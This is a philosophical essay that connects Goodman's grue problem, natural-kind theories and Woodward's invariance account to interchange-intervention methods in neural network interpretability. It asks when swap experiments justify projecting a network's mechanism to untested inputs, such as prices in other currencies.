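# Invariance under intervention and the projectibility of neural network mechanism kinds

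## Projectible groupings, mechanisms and the question that connects them

A grouping is projectible when findings about some of its members give good reason to expect the same of the rest. Philosophers have studied this idea since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly through examples such as emeralds, copper and biological species. It matters for neural networks because nobody can test a network on every input it will meet, so any general claim about what a network does goes beyond the cases tested.

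Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked a language model whether the price of an item, in dollars, lay between two bounds. The model was 96 per cent accurate. Accuracy fell to 91 per cent when they changed the currency sign, even though the arithmetic stayed the same, since 7.50 lies between 5 and 10 in any currency. The dollar result therefore carried over mostly, though not completely.

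Whether anyone had good reason to expect that beforehand depends on whether the dollar and lira prompts (the texts a user gives the model) belong to one kind. If the model handles both by comparing the price with each bound, tests on dollar prompts are evidence about lira prompts. But if it relies on something specific to dollar prices, we need to test the lira prompts separately.

One proposal is to group cases by the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and to trust such a grouping for new cases to the degree that swapping the network's internal states between cases gives the same results across contexts. Researchers who study the insides of networks and philosophers have each supplied parts of this proposal, mostly without reference to each other, so how the parts fit together needs as much attention as the parts themselves.

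### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed that instances support some generalisations but not others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think the next piece will, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think the next man is. Both inferences have the same logical form, so the difference must lie in the groupings and properties they involve.

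Goodman made the point sharp with an invented word. An object is *grue* if someone first observes it before a fixed date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. Let the date be the start of 2050, the one that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue, because people examined it before 2050 and found it green. The same stones therefore support two generalisations equally well, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and these disagree about the first emerald that somebody digs up in 2050. By the first generalisation it will be green, and by the second it will be blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this. The two predictions concern different stones from the ones already in the drawer.)

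People project "green" but not "grue", and it is hard to say why. Goodman showed that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" can't explain the difference. He introduced a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if first observed before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2050, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions. He called predicates like "green" projectible. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) objects that this label only names the solution. Without an independent account of projectibility, nobody can use it to decide which predicates to trust.

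We can define a predicate like "grue" for the price case. Call an answer *dright* if the prompt is in dollars and the answer is correct, or if the prompt is in another currency and the answer is "yes", whatever the numbers. Every correct answer to a dollar prompt is also dright, so a thousand successful dollar tests fit "this network answers correctly" and "this network answers drightly" equally well. The two hypotheses first differ on a lira price that falls outside its bounds. Nobody seriously worries that emeralds are grue, but the corresponding hypothesis is sometimes true of networks. An engineer could train a dright network on purpose in an afternoon, and ordinary training might produce a milder version unintentionally.

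### Natural kinds

A common response to Goodman appeals to natural kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), calling a kind natural means that the grouping reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people who do the grouping. Gold is a standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "footwear under a hundred dollars" as an example of a grouping that reflects human interests.

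People usually expect natural kinds to be projectible because their members share more than the features first used to recognise them. All samples of gold share an atomic structure that accounts for their colour, malleability and resistance to most acids. Someone who identifies a new sample as gold can therefore predict a good deal about it without repeating the tests. By contrast, the name "jade" covers two distinct minerals that look alike, so a finding about the makeup of one may not hold for the other.

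Most accounts treat this support for induction as necessary, but not as sufficient, for a natural kind. John Stuart Mill remarked that white things share a property but do not form a kind. Some philosophers go further and equate how natural a kind is with how projectible it is, which makes naturalness a matter of degree.

W. V. Quine used the connection to answer Goodman. He argued that "green" is projectible because green things form a kind, and that two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one and a blue one that are both grue. This answer requires knowing which resemblances count. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) raises this difficulty in physics, where it is hard to say why the concept of a quark should be more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that theories built on quarks succeed. If success in projection is the test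 of naturalness, we cannot use naturalness to decide in advance what to project.

Given that objection, any proposal about kinds of network behaviour must identify the grouping by evidence other than the past success of projections across it. Shared mechanism is an attractive candidate because researchers can investigate it directly by examining the network's internals. The fact that networks are artefacts does not in itself rule out natural kinds of network behaviour, because "natural" describes the grouping rather than the origin of its members. Chemists, for example, classify synthetic elements as elements.

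### Networks as causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A language model first cuts the text into short pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using fixed multipliers set during training (the weights) and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for every possible next piece of text. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ for each input.

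A researcher can read any activation in a neural network, and can also halt the run partway, replace the activation with another number, and let the remaining layers continue from there. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) contrast this with neuroscience, where researchers have no such access to a living brain. With artificial networks, they point out, the only limit is how much computation the tools require.

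They build a tiny network by hand to show what overwriting does. Two of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed two units. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give activations of 2 and 0, while inputs of 4 and 4 give 0 and 0. The two activations are therefore equal exactly when the two inputs are, and the later layers use this. If someone feeds in 3 and 1 and then overwrites the 2 with a 0, the rest of the network computes exactly what it would have for a matching pair.

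To say what such an experiment establishes, researchers borrow the notion of a causal model. A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and for each variable a function that fixes its value from the values of other variables. That function is the variable's *mechanism*. The price task needs only three variables beyond the prompt itself:

- P is true if the price is above the lower bound.
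- Q is true if the price is below the upper bound.
- Y, the answer, is "yes" if P and Q are both true, and "no" otherwise.

With bounds of 5 and 10 and a price of 12, P is true, Q is false and Y is "no". An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If we intervene only on Q, setting it to true, Y becomes "yes" even though the price is still 12. The intervention replaces the mechanism of Q with a constant and leaves the mechanisms of P and Y unchanged.

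Someone who finds out that Q is true learns that the price is below 10, but someone who sets Q learns nothing about the price, because setting Q cuts the connection between them. This is why interventions can show things that observation misses. For example, an activation in a network may be high whenever Q is true and still play no part in the answer. A researcher who only observes the activation will see the correlation, but one who overwrites it will also see that the answer does not change.

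A network is already a causal model, with an enormous number of variables. The three-variable model is a much smaller *high-level model*, proposed as a description of what the network computes. Testing that description also requires an *alignment*, a map from P and Q to the internal states of the network that stand for them. "The mechanism" behind a behaviour usually means the whole route from input to answer in the high-level model, and "mechanism kind" uses the word in the same sense.

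Correct answers alone do not show which mechanism a network uses. Huang and colleagues observe that their model might take a shortcut in the price task. Once the price has failed the lower-bound check, the model may answer "no" without checking the upper bound. The answer is correct either way, so counting correct answers cannot reveal the shortcut, but a swap could. Suppose we copy whatever state stands for Q from a run with a price of 3, which is below both bounds, into a run with a price of 12. If the network checked 3 against the upper bound, the copied state carries the value "true" and the answer for 12 should flip to "yes". If it skipped the check, there is no such value to copy, and one would expect the answer to stay "no". In that case, prices below the lower bound would be like jade, because they would get the same answer as other wrong prices through a different mechanism.

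### What a mechanism kind can group

A *mechanism kind* is a set of cases grouped because the same mechanism is said to produce the behaviour in each. The cases can be inputs, tasks or whole networks, and the evidence needed depends on which they are.

With inputs to a single network, the question is whether the network processes the dollar prompt and the lira prompt in the same way. Both runs use the same weights and internal layout, so a researcher can copy a state from one directly into the other. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use such swaps to sort inputs in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained a small language model to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C" and found an internal state that behaved as if it represented the whole answer, but only on inputs where A and B were not both true. On those inputs the answer equals C, so a state that tracks C alone is enough. The network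 had answered correctly whether or not A and B were both true, so "inputs the network gets right" was too coarse a grouping for that state.

Tasks are harder to group. When answering multiple-choice questions, a network seems to compute the position of the right option before it produces the letter. Huang and colleagues note the likeness to a task in which the model must pick out the only name in a sentence that isn't repeated, where a variable for the name's position plays a similar role. In the model they mainly studied, the best place to intervene on the position variable was around layers 9 to 12 for the names and layer 17 for the multiple-choice questions. The tasks could share one mechanism for choosing from a list that runs at different depths, or they could use two mechanisms that happen to fit that description. Only a shared mechanism would give much reason to expect that a discovery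 about one task holds for the other.

The direct swap usually cannot be done with whole networks, because networks of different sizes have activations of different lengths, and even networks of the same size may arrange them differently. They have to be compared through a high-level model that each network implements in its own way. Such groupings resemble what philosophers call functional kinds. Knives, for example, can be steel, glass or sharp stone, and are grouped by what they do. Philosophers disagree about whether functional kinds are natural kinds, partly because things that share little besides a function may support few inferences beyond that function.

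A claim that two networks share a mechanism is also incomplete unless it specifies the level of description. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general recipe for training networks, and Adam, a more specific version of it. Two programs can run the same algorithm under the general description but different algorithms under the specific one.

The proposal's main case is inputs to a single network, where the swap is most direct and the most experiments have been published. Conclusions about inputs do not automatically extend to tasks or networks.

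### Two questions

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, comes close to joining the philosophical and experimental halves. Reynolds takes projectibility from Goodman and asks when evidence about a language model, together with its tools and records, warrants expectations about its success on nearby tasks. This evidence concerns the routes by which errors get corrected, such as retrieval or running code, rather than activations, and Reynolds states that a profile of such routes is not itself a kind. Reynolds also usefully distinguishes the evidence that warrants a projection from the causal relations in the world that make the projection reliable. In the price case, swap results would be the evidence, and the network's comparison of the price with its bounds, if it really carries this out, would make the projection reliable.

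Does stability in the results of interventions make a grouping more projectible? A result is stable when it persists as the context changes, where the context is everything not included in the proposed mechanism, such as wording, language, topic and prompt length. If swaps of P and Q have the predicted effects in English and in French, with long prompts and short ones, it is natural to feel more confident about lira. But extending the results to an untested context is itself an induction, and someone following Goodman can write a grue-like rule for swap results as easily as for emeralds. The proposal therefore still relies on induction. Its defenders can claim that swap results are better grounds for projection than a record of correct answers, but that claim needs an argument as well as experimental support.

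The other question is how to measure projectibility. Researchers usually report swap experiments as a single number, *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the output the high-level model predicts. Projectibility also seems to come in degrees, but IIA doesn't measure it, because a score of 0.9 could come from a mechanism that works nine times in ten in every currency or from one that works perfectly in nine currencies and never in the tenth. Li and colleagues make the general complaint that the score gives little information about where a description holds, which is what someone with a list of prices in lira needs to know.

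## The argument from invariance to projectibility

Anyone who expects swap results from dollar prompts to carry over to lira is assuming that a relation holds under conditions in which nobody has tested it. Philosophers of science have studied which relations keep holding when conditions change, mostly to understand what makes an explanation good. James Woodward developed a particularly detailed account. He designed it for explanation, but the argument for projecting across a mechanism kind can start from it.

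### Invariance and stability

Biology, psychology and economics seem to explain things even though they have few exceptionless laws. This is a problem for the older view that to explain an event is to derive it from such a law of nature. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, therefore asks whether a generalisation is invariant rather than whether it is a law. An invariant generalisation describes how one variable would change if somebody intervened on another, and it would continue to hold under at least some such interventions.

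For Woodward, a manipulation of X counts as an intervention for testing whether X affects Y only if it is the sole source of the change in X, influences Y only through X, and is not correlated with Y's other causes. In a drug trial, for example, patients who learn that they are getting the drug may recover because they feel hopeful. The researchers have then influenced recovery by a route other than the drug, and they learn little from the trial about whether the drug works.

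Woodward's barometer example shows why interventions matter. Falling air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so the two are correlated. Suppose somebody repeatedly picks a reading at random and fixes the dial there. This will not change when storms occur, so the correlation will break down. The relation between readings and storms is therefore not invariant under these interventions, even though it was reliable when nobody interfered with the dial.

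A spring gives a better example of a relation that is invariant within limits. Hooke's law gives the force of a stretched spring as F = −KX, where X is the extension, K is the spring's stiffness, and the minus sign means that the force pulls against the stretch. A spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre pulls back with 2 newtons when we stretch it by 2 centimetres, and with 4 newtons when we stretch it by 4. The relation holds while we change X from outside, so it is invariant over these extensions. The invariance has a limit, because if we stretch the spring by half a metre, the metal may deform permanently, and the formula would then give the wrong force.

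We can also break the law without stretching the spring too far. If we cut the spring in half, each half is twice as stiff as the whole, so stretching one half by 2 centimetres produces a force of 4 newtons. Heating the spring to a high temperature also changes its stiffness. Neither the cut nor the temperature appears in the formula, so these are background changes, and they mark the limits of the law's *stability*. The law is stable under changes that make no difference to the force, such as moving the spring to another room or painting it.

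Woodward's 2000 paper distinguishes changes to a relation's own variables from changes in the background, but uses "invariance" for continuing to hold under either. Separate words are useful because a relation can have one property without the other. The barometer relation is stable under many background changes but fails when someone moves the dial. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, use "stable" for causal generalisations that remain true in a wide range of background circumstances, which is close to the usage here. The subtitle of Woodward's *Law and Explanation in Biology* (2001) calls invariance "the kind of stability that matters". Cartwright complains that writers on this subject mix several senses of "invariance", "intervention" and "causal law", and warns that the supposed link between invariance and causal laws is false if the senses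 are wrongly paired.

Invariance comes in degrees. Haavelmo, an early econometrician whom Woodward quotes, imagined measuring how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on its accelerator pedal. The resulting rule might be very accurate on a flat, dry road but fail on a hill, in a headwind or after a change of spark plugs. The engineering principles behind the car still hold in all these cases. They are more invariant than the pedal rule because any change that breaks them also breaks the rule, while some changes break only the rule.

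That method of comparison works only when one range of changes contains the other. If one relation survives hills but not headwinds, and another survives headwinds but not hills, the method cannot rank them. Woodward also suggests that each field has changes that matter most to it. Economists care whether the historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment would survive a change in people's price expectations, but care little that brain surgery on the whole population would disrupt it. A researcher who calls a network mechanism "highly invariant" also has to decide which changes count, and the mathematics of swapping does not determine this.

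A relation can have exceptions and still be explanatory. The ideal gas law fails at very high pressures but explains the behaviour of gases well elsewhere. A relation also does not need wide *scope*, Woodward's term for the number of actual systems it describes. If only one spring in the universe had a stiffness of exactly 100 newtons per metre, Hooke's law with that value could still be highly invariant for that spring.

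### From invariance to projection

Woodward's 2000 paper lists projectibility among the traditional marks of a law, but claims that only one of those marks, support for counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if something had been different), bears on whether a generalisation is invariant. This is compatible with the argument needed here, which runs from invariance to projectibility, but the paper does not make that argument. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a blog post in the same tradition, comes closer, defending the preference for relatively invariant causal relations partly on the ground that they are more "exportable" to new situations with different background conditions.

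We can turn that remark into an explicit argument. What follows is a reconstruction from these sources rather than a quotation from any of them:

1. To project a finding to a new case is to bet that a relation found in the old cases survives the differences between them and the new one.
2. The relation is invariant and stable across a known range of differences.
3. The new case differs from the old ones only within that range.
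4. Therefore the projection to the new case is warranted.

The first premise only defines projection, and experiments are supposed to establish the second. I expect most disputes in practice to be about the third, because it concerns an untested case.

 

Suppose swaps of Q, the check against the upper bound, have had the predicted effects with dollars, euros and pounds. A lira prompt changes the currency, which the tests also varied. But everyday prices in Italian lira ran into the thousands, so a realistic lira prompt also contains longer numbers, which the network may process differently. The argument applies only if somebody notices that the numbers are longer and knows whether the tests covered numbers of that length.

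Woodward's account makes this easier in one way. To use a relation, we need to know that the present case lies inside the range where it holds, but not exactly where that range ends. Nineteenth-century physicists used Maxwell's equations successfully without knowing that the equations fail at scales where quantum effects matter. Similarly, someone could be confident about how the network would treat a lira prompt with small numbers without knowing how it would treat prices in the billions.

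But Woodward concedes that scientists often find out whether a case lies inside the range only by trying it. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of a pair of genes has an even chance of passing into a sperm or egg cell. The law holds for most genes but fails for one that causes taillessness in house mice, and we couldn't predict this exception from the law itself. If we had to test every new case in this way, we would no longer be projecting. The argument therefore requires that we can use what we know about why a relation holds to judge which differences are likely to matter before we test them.

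Whether invariance contributes anything to projectibility is also less obvious than it looks. Forecasters can rely on barometers next week even though the relation between readings and storms is not invariant under intervention. Woodward gives a similar example of a museum whose policy is to hang all its Sisley paintings in room 18. A visitor who knows this can infer that a painting in room 17 is not a Sisley, although that inference would fail if someone carried a Sisley into room 17. A stable correlation is enough for projection as long as the background conditions persist.

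Invariance matters when a new case changes a variable in an unfamiliar way. A barometer in a pressurised aircraft cabin no longer tracks the weather outside, and someone who had changed its reading by hand would already have known that the reading does not control storms. Similarly, an activation may accompany the right answer without contributing to it. A new prompt may then produce one without the other, and researchers would have no warning of this unless they had already tried overwriting the activation.

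A mechanism usually contains several relations, and the argument has to cover each of them. Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, describes mechanisms in the same terms as single causal relations, as information about which factors make a difference to which, organised in space and time. In the price case, the lower-bound check, the upper-bound check and the step that combines them could each fail in a different context, so evidence that swaps of P work in French is not evidence that swaps of Q do.

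The argument also works better for some mechanism kinds than others. Woodward points out that applying one formula to both plastic and copper springs widens its scope but does not make it more invariant, because there may be no sensible way to change a plastic spring into a copper one while keeping the formula true throughout. Two prompts to the same network are like two stretches of one spring, but two separately trained networks are more like springs of different materials. Interventions on one network may therefore provide little evidence about another, unless there is some further reason to expect the two to work alike.

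### The causal reply to grue

If a green emerald that somebody examined this year had instead gone unexamined until 2050, it would still have been green, because examining a stone does not affect its colour. But it would not have been grue, since an emerald that nobody examines before 2050 is grue only if it is blue. Because being green, unlike being grue, does not depend on whether the emerald is examined, we have grounds for the argument's third premise when we project "green" but not when we project "grue".

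Frank Jackson defended a reply of this kind in 1975, and Peter Godfrey-Smith has defended another version since 2003, both in terms of counterfactuals. Restating it in terms of interventions is a small step, since an intervention is one way to make the "if" part of a counterfactual true, but the restatement is an inference from their work and Woodward's.

Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, describes how the versions differ. Jackson requires us to know that the emerald would not have been grue if unobserved. Godfrey-Smith requires only that the relevant counterfactuals be true, and Samir Okasha and Alfred Schramm require only that we believe them. If belief is enough, two researchers with opposite beliefs about how a network treats currency could both be warranted in opposite predictions about lira, whereas if truth is required, at most one of them is, though perhaps neither can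 tell which.

The reply depends more on stability than on invariance. Examination is not a variable in "all emeralds are green", so it is a background condition. It is also doubtful that this generalization is invariant in Woodward's sense, because that would require interventions on whether something is an emerald. Woodward doubts that we have any coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout, and changing an emerald into some other stone seems hardly clearer.

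Goodman also invented a grouping that is a counterexample to the simplest version of the reply. An *emerose* is either an emerald that someone has observed or a rose that nobody has. Every observed emerose is green, and each would still have been green if unobserved, yet nobody should conclude that unobserved roses are green. Observation affects whether something is an emerose, not what colour it is. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the account in 1980 to require that both the property and the grouping be independent of observation. Anyone who projects across a mechanism kind needs the same precaution. If a researcher puts a prompt into the kind only after a swap on it has succeeded, the success rate within the kind is not evidence about future prompts.

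The main objection to the causal reply is that a grue-speaker can make a parallel argument. They hold that the emerald would have been grue even if nobody had examined it, and so would have been blue. This counterfactual seems to justify projecting "grue" if ours justifies projecting "green". Adina Roskies, Robert Schwartz and Christopher Dorst have all made versions of this objection. In *Bet Accepted* (2018), Dorst argues that a related solution by Wolfgang Freitag begs the question because it tacitly assumes counterfactuals that a grue-speaker would dispute.

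Warren's answer depends on what the believer in grue disagrees with us about. If they think that observing an emerald affects its colour, they are mistaken about the physical world, and our general scientific knowledge counts against their view. Goodman's point that "green" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen" does not help them here, because everyone can accept it without accepting that a stone's colour depends on whether someone has looked at it.

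Dorst suggests, more radically, that the believer in grue accepts all the physical facts and differs only about similarity. To them, grue things look alike, so in the situation most similar to ours in which nobody examined the emerald, it is blue. Warren replies that such a person no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would", and that their way of talking also serves them badly. Suppose the date in the definition is the start of 2020 and someone digs up a new emerald today. The believer in grue infers that it is blue, looks at it, and sees that it is green. Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, also attacks the supposed symmetry between grue and green, arguing that it holds perfectly only in contrived circumstances.

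Warren's 2020 example is most convincing for dates that have already passed. Believers in grue can always choose a later date. Warren notes that they will be proved wrong again when that date arrives, but expecting this is itself a projection. The other half of the answer seems stronger to me because it turns a dispute about words into one about whether observation changes colour, which we know a lot about.

 

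We know much less about what changes a network's answers. The dright network answers correctly in dollars and says "yes" to everything in other currencies. Optics gives us reason to think that examining emeralds does not affect their colour, but we have no comparable theory to show that a currency sign cannot affect a network's answer, and Huang and colleagues found that changing the sign lowered accuracy. We can rule out one kind of grue-like rule without experiments. A network with fixed weights computes the same scores from the same prompt in 2050 as it does now, so its answers cannot depend on the date unless the input carries information about the date. Currency, language and length are features of the input, so for them the causal reply needs evidence about the particular network.

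### Projecting the invariance itself

That evidence is always limited. Someone who stretches a spring by 2, 3 and 4 centimetres has tested three extensions, and goes beyond those tests in saying that Hooke's law holds at 3.5 centimetres, or next year. Every measurement so far also fits a rival law on which the spring obeys Hooke's formula until 2050 and pulls twice as hard afterwards. Since invariance concerns what would happen under interventions that nobody has carried out, the second premise of the argument already contains a projection.

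Moving from correlations to causes does not avoid the problem of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that David Hume's original argument was already about inferences to causal connections. Interventions also presuppose causal knowledge. For the nailed barometer to count as a proper experiment, we have to assume that the nail does not affect the storms by some other route. Woodward accepts this but denies that it is viciously circular, because the assumption concerns causal relations other than the one being tested. That defends the individual experiment, but we also learned about those other relations by induction.

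The most promising reply is to give up trying to justify induction from nothing. Warren takes this approach, arguing that the knowledge behind Jackson's counterfactuals comes from a long process of observation, induction, deduction and especially inference to the best explanation, and that we may use it to judge a new inference unless we are doubting everything at once. The argument from invariance then concludes only that, if we are entitled to project anything, interventions give us better grounds for doing so than observation alone.

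There is good reason to believe this, because interventions separate factors that normally occur together and so eliminate rival hypotheses that more observations of the same kind would not. For example, no number of correct answers to dollar prompts can rule out the shortcut or the dright rule, but swapping the state for Q can expose the shortcut, and changing only the currency can expose the dright rule.

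Interventions do not eliminate every rival hypothesis, and their number matters less than whether they varied the things that could plausibly make a difference. Swaps in twenty currencies, all with two-digit prices, are poor evidence about a price of 45,000 lira. Swaps in three currencies with prices of many lengths might be better evidence.

### Choosing the variables

The remaining objection is that invariance belongs to relations between variables, and somebody has to choose the variables. Woodward begins *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) by noting that many methods of causal inference yield different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), Woodward's 2003 definition of causation was relative to a chosen set of variables, and in 2008 he removed this relativity from the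 most general notion of cause.

The grue problem arises again for springs if we use odd variables. Let X* be a spring's extension if someone stretches it before 2050, and twice its extension if they stretch it later. The relation F = −KX* has passed every test that Hooke's law has passed, under the same interventions. If we describe springs with X*, the argument from invariance supports expecting double the force for a given extension after 2050.

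One reply is to restrict which variables can be treated as causes. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines's example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of different types that can affect the heart differently. Raising the total by ten points is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because its effect depends on which type goes up. The proposed constraint is, roughly, that a variable is suitable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined.

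Grue seems to violate this constraint, but only if we assume that an unexamined emerald would stay green. On that assumption, we could make an examined green emerald not grue either by painting it blue or by arranging that nobody examined it in time. The painted stone would reflect blue light and the unexamined one would reflect green light, so "make it not grue" would be as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol". The believer in grue denies the assumption, so the constraint helps only someone who already has the background knowledge on which the causal reply relied.

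It would not guarantee useful variables either. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's approach lacks effective constraints on variables, and as a result either cannot prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations so high-level that they are nearly vacuous. The price task has such a vacuous description. Suppose a high-level model has a single variable, "the answer the network is about to give", and we align it with the network's final internal state. Copying that state from one run to another will change the output as predicted, whether the prompts use dollars or lira, English or French. The relation is about as invariant and stable as any in the network, and we can safely project it to new prompts, but we cannot use it to predict whether the answer to a new prompt will be right. Researchers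 who work with networks choose the alignment as well as the variables, so they have even more freedom than someone describing a spring.

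## Other explanations of why kinds support induction

Neurologists know roughly what to expect from a patient with multiple sclerosis because they have seen the disease in other people. The patient may lose some vision, show lesions on a brain scan and respond well to drugs that dampen the immune system. Philosophers of natural kinds usually start from clusters of properties like this rather than from relations that stay invariant under intervention. They disagree about why such clusters support prediction.

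They disagree about the *ground* of projectibility, meaning the facts that make a projection reliable. Reynolds distinguished this ground from the *evidence* that warrants the projection. A lesion on a scan is evidence that a patient's disability will probably get worse, but the disability gets worse because the nerve fibres lose their insulation. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, similarly separates the fact that a category is projectible from people's recognition of that fact. Someone could therefore deny that causal invariance is the ground of projectibility and still run swap experiments to find out which groupings are projectible.

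### A mechanism that holds the cluster together

Richard Boyd argued that many kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. Each member of such a kind has most of a set of properties, though perhaps no single property belongs to every member, and a mechanism keeps the properties together. Boyd wanted to show that a kind can have fuzzy edges without being a human convention. Onishi and Serpico (2021) explain in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* that the mechanism was supposed to give the grouping a natural basis.

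Diseases fit this account well. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* describes how, in multiple sclerosis, immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and draw in other immune cells. The damage leaves plaques and disrupts signals along the fibres. Plaques on the optic nerve cause loss of vision, and plaques in the brain or spinal cord appear as lesions on a scan. Drugs that dampen immune activity help many patients because that activity drives the damage. A doctor who finds some of these properties has reason to expect the others, since one process produces them all.

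One argument that induction needs an underlying process comes from Christopher Peacocke, whom Slater quotes. He imagines a roulette wheel that lands on red a hundred times, of which we watch the first fifty. The generalisation that all hundred spins land on red is true, and it explains why we saw only red. But if we know that the wheel is fair, we are not justified in betting on red for the fifty-first spin. Peacocke concludes that we also need to believe in some condition that explains why all the spins land on red. In Boyd's account, the mechanism provides that condition.

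A mechanism also gives us reason to expect shared properties that nobody has looked for yet. Onishi and Serpico describe the discovery of tiny gears on the hind legs of a young planthopper, which synchronise the legs when it jumps. Biologists could reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have them. Something so intricate is unlikely to be an accident, and whatever produced it in one insect, whether genes, selection or development, has probably also affected the others.

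Chemical elements are a problem for the account. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains many of gold's properties, but having 79 protons is not something that interacting parts do. De Canson grants this and defends the account only for diseases. Even some medical conditions, such as low iron, look like states rather than processes. De Canson answers that low iron alone often produces no symptoms and is not a disease. Iron deficiency anaemia is a disease, and it has a mechanism, in which the shortage of iron lowers haemoglobin and so deprives tissues of oxygen.

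Boyd's original formulation was looser than the one most of the literature discusses. De Canson notes that in 1988 Boyd also allowed clusters in which some properties favour the presence of the others, with no underlying mechanism.

### Causal relations without a mechanism

Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but does not require a mechanism or homeostasis. Gold's *core* properties are its atomic number, 79, and one of the few mass numbers that make the nucleus stable. When enough such atoms come together under the right conditions, these properties cause *derivative* ones, such as a melting point of 1337 kelvin and a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. Khalidi represents this as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and identifies natural kinds with points from which many arrows lead, directly or indirectly, to other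 properties. In multiple sclerosis, the immune attack on myelin would be such a point, so Khalidi's and Boyd's accounts of this disease are similar.

Khalidi holds that these causal relations ground projectibility even when we do not reason from cause to effect. Someone can infer gold's melting point from its colour, lustre and malleability, although none of these causes the melting point. The inference works because gold's core properties cause all four.

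Khalidi tests the account with an invented case in which a capricious billionaire has a factory make thousands of identical, useless widgets. If each has a mass of exactly 1.123 kilograms, a length of 10.456 centimetres and a peculiar shape, we could perhaps infer from the mass and length of the next one that it is plastic. Khalidi still considers the widgets a poor candidate for a natural kind, because their properties come from a blueprint and do not cause one another or jointly cause anything else. Khalidi's account, like most, therefore does not treat projectibility as sufficient for being a natural kind.

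Khalidi also defines projectibility for pairs of predicates. "Emerald" is projectible relative to "green", since we can infer that the next emerald will be green, but not relative to "oval". One kind can be more projectible than another by supporting generalisations with fewer exceptions or by supporting a greater variety of them. Gold supports a great many generalisations, while electrons support few beyond the charge, mass and spin that identify them, though those few are very strict.

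Khalidi's account is the rival closest to the argument from invariance. He takes the meaning of the arrows in his causal graph from Woodward. Roughly, X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold everything else fixed. Every arrow therefore represents a claim about what interventions would do. Khalidi allows an exception in fundamental physics, where he accepts that the core properties of particles such as electrons may occur together as a brute fact.

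### Stability, whatever produces it

Slater thinks that a causal mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for projectibility. To show that it is not sufficient, he describes a guest room with its own thermostat. A thermostat is a very clear case of a homeostatic mechanism, but if its wiring is unreliable, the room's temperature will be too. Slater could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails, but the robot might also fail. Guests need a stable temperature, and the existence of a mechanism does not guarantee one.

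Slater argues that mechanisms are unnecessary, using the example of two fruit fly species, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which look almost identical but do not interbreed. We might reasonably treat their whole genus as a kind, but interbreeding cannot hold its shared properties together. Although common descent explains the resemblance, Slater argues that the properties have persisted largely because nothing has disturbed them, rather than because a mechanism has resisted disturbance. A cluster can also last even if it began by luck, just as an archer who won yesterday's tournament by a fluke will still have won it tomorrow.

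The *stable property cluster* account therefore requires only that the properties stay together reliably enough. Slater compares them to a clique of friends: if we see three of them at the shopping centre, the other two are probably there as well. To make this precise, let F be the whole cluster and F₁ some of its properties. The cluster is stable if, for many such choices of F₁ and for every relevant supposition p,

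p □→ ([F₁]x ⇒ [F]x)

The box-arrow means "if p had been the case, then it would have been the case that", and the double arrow means that having the first set of properties makes having the cluster probable. The condition must also hold when we nest several suppositions. For multiple sclerosis, F₁ might be vision loss and lesions on a scan, and p might be that the patient went to a different hospital.

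Each p must be consistent with the laws of nature and with the connections it is used to test, and it must be relevant to the field that uses the kind. For example, doctors care whether a pattern would survive a change of dose, but not whether it would survive a different course of human evolution. A cluster can therefore be a natural kind for one science but not for another, which Slater accepts.

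Onishi and Serpico object that stability alone cannot justify some inductions scientists make. Someone who knows only that certain planthopper properties stay together has no reason to expect newly discovered gears to belong with them. Stability also cannot explain why solid and molten gold, whose properties differ, are two states of one kind. Slater could answer with a point he already makes, that investigating mechanisms is often a good way to find out which properties are stable. This answer is reasonable, but Slater would still need mechanisms as evidence when a property or context is new, which is exactly when projection is hardest.

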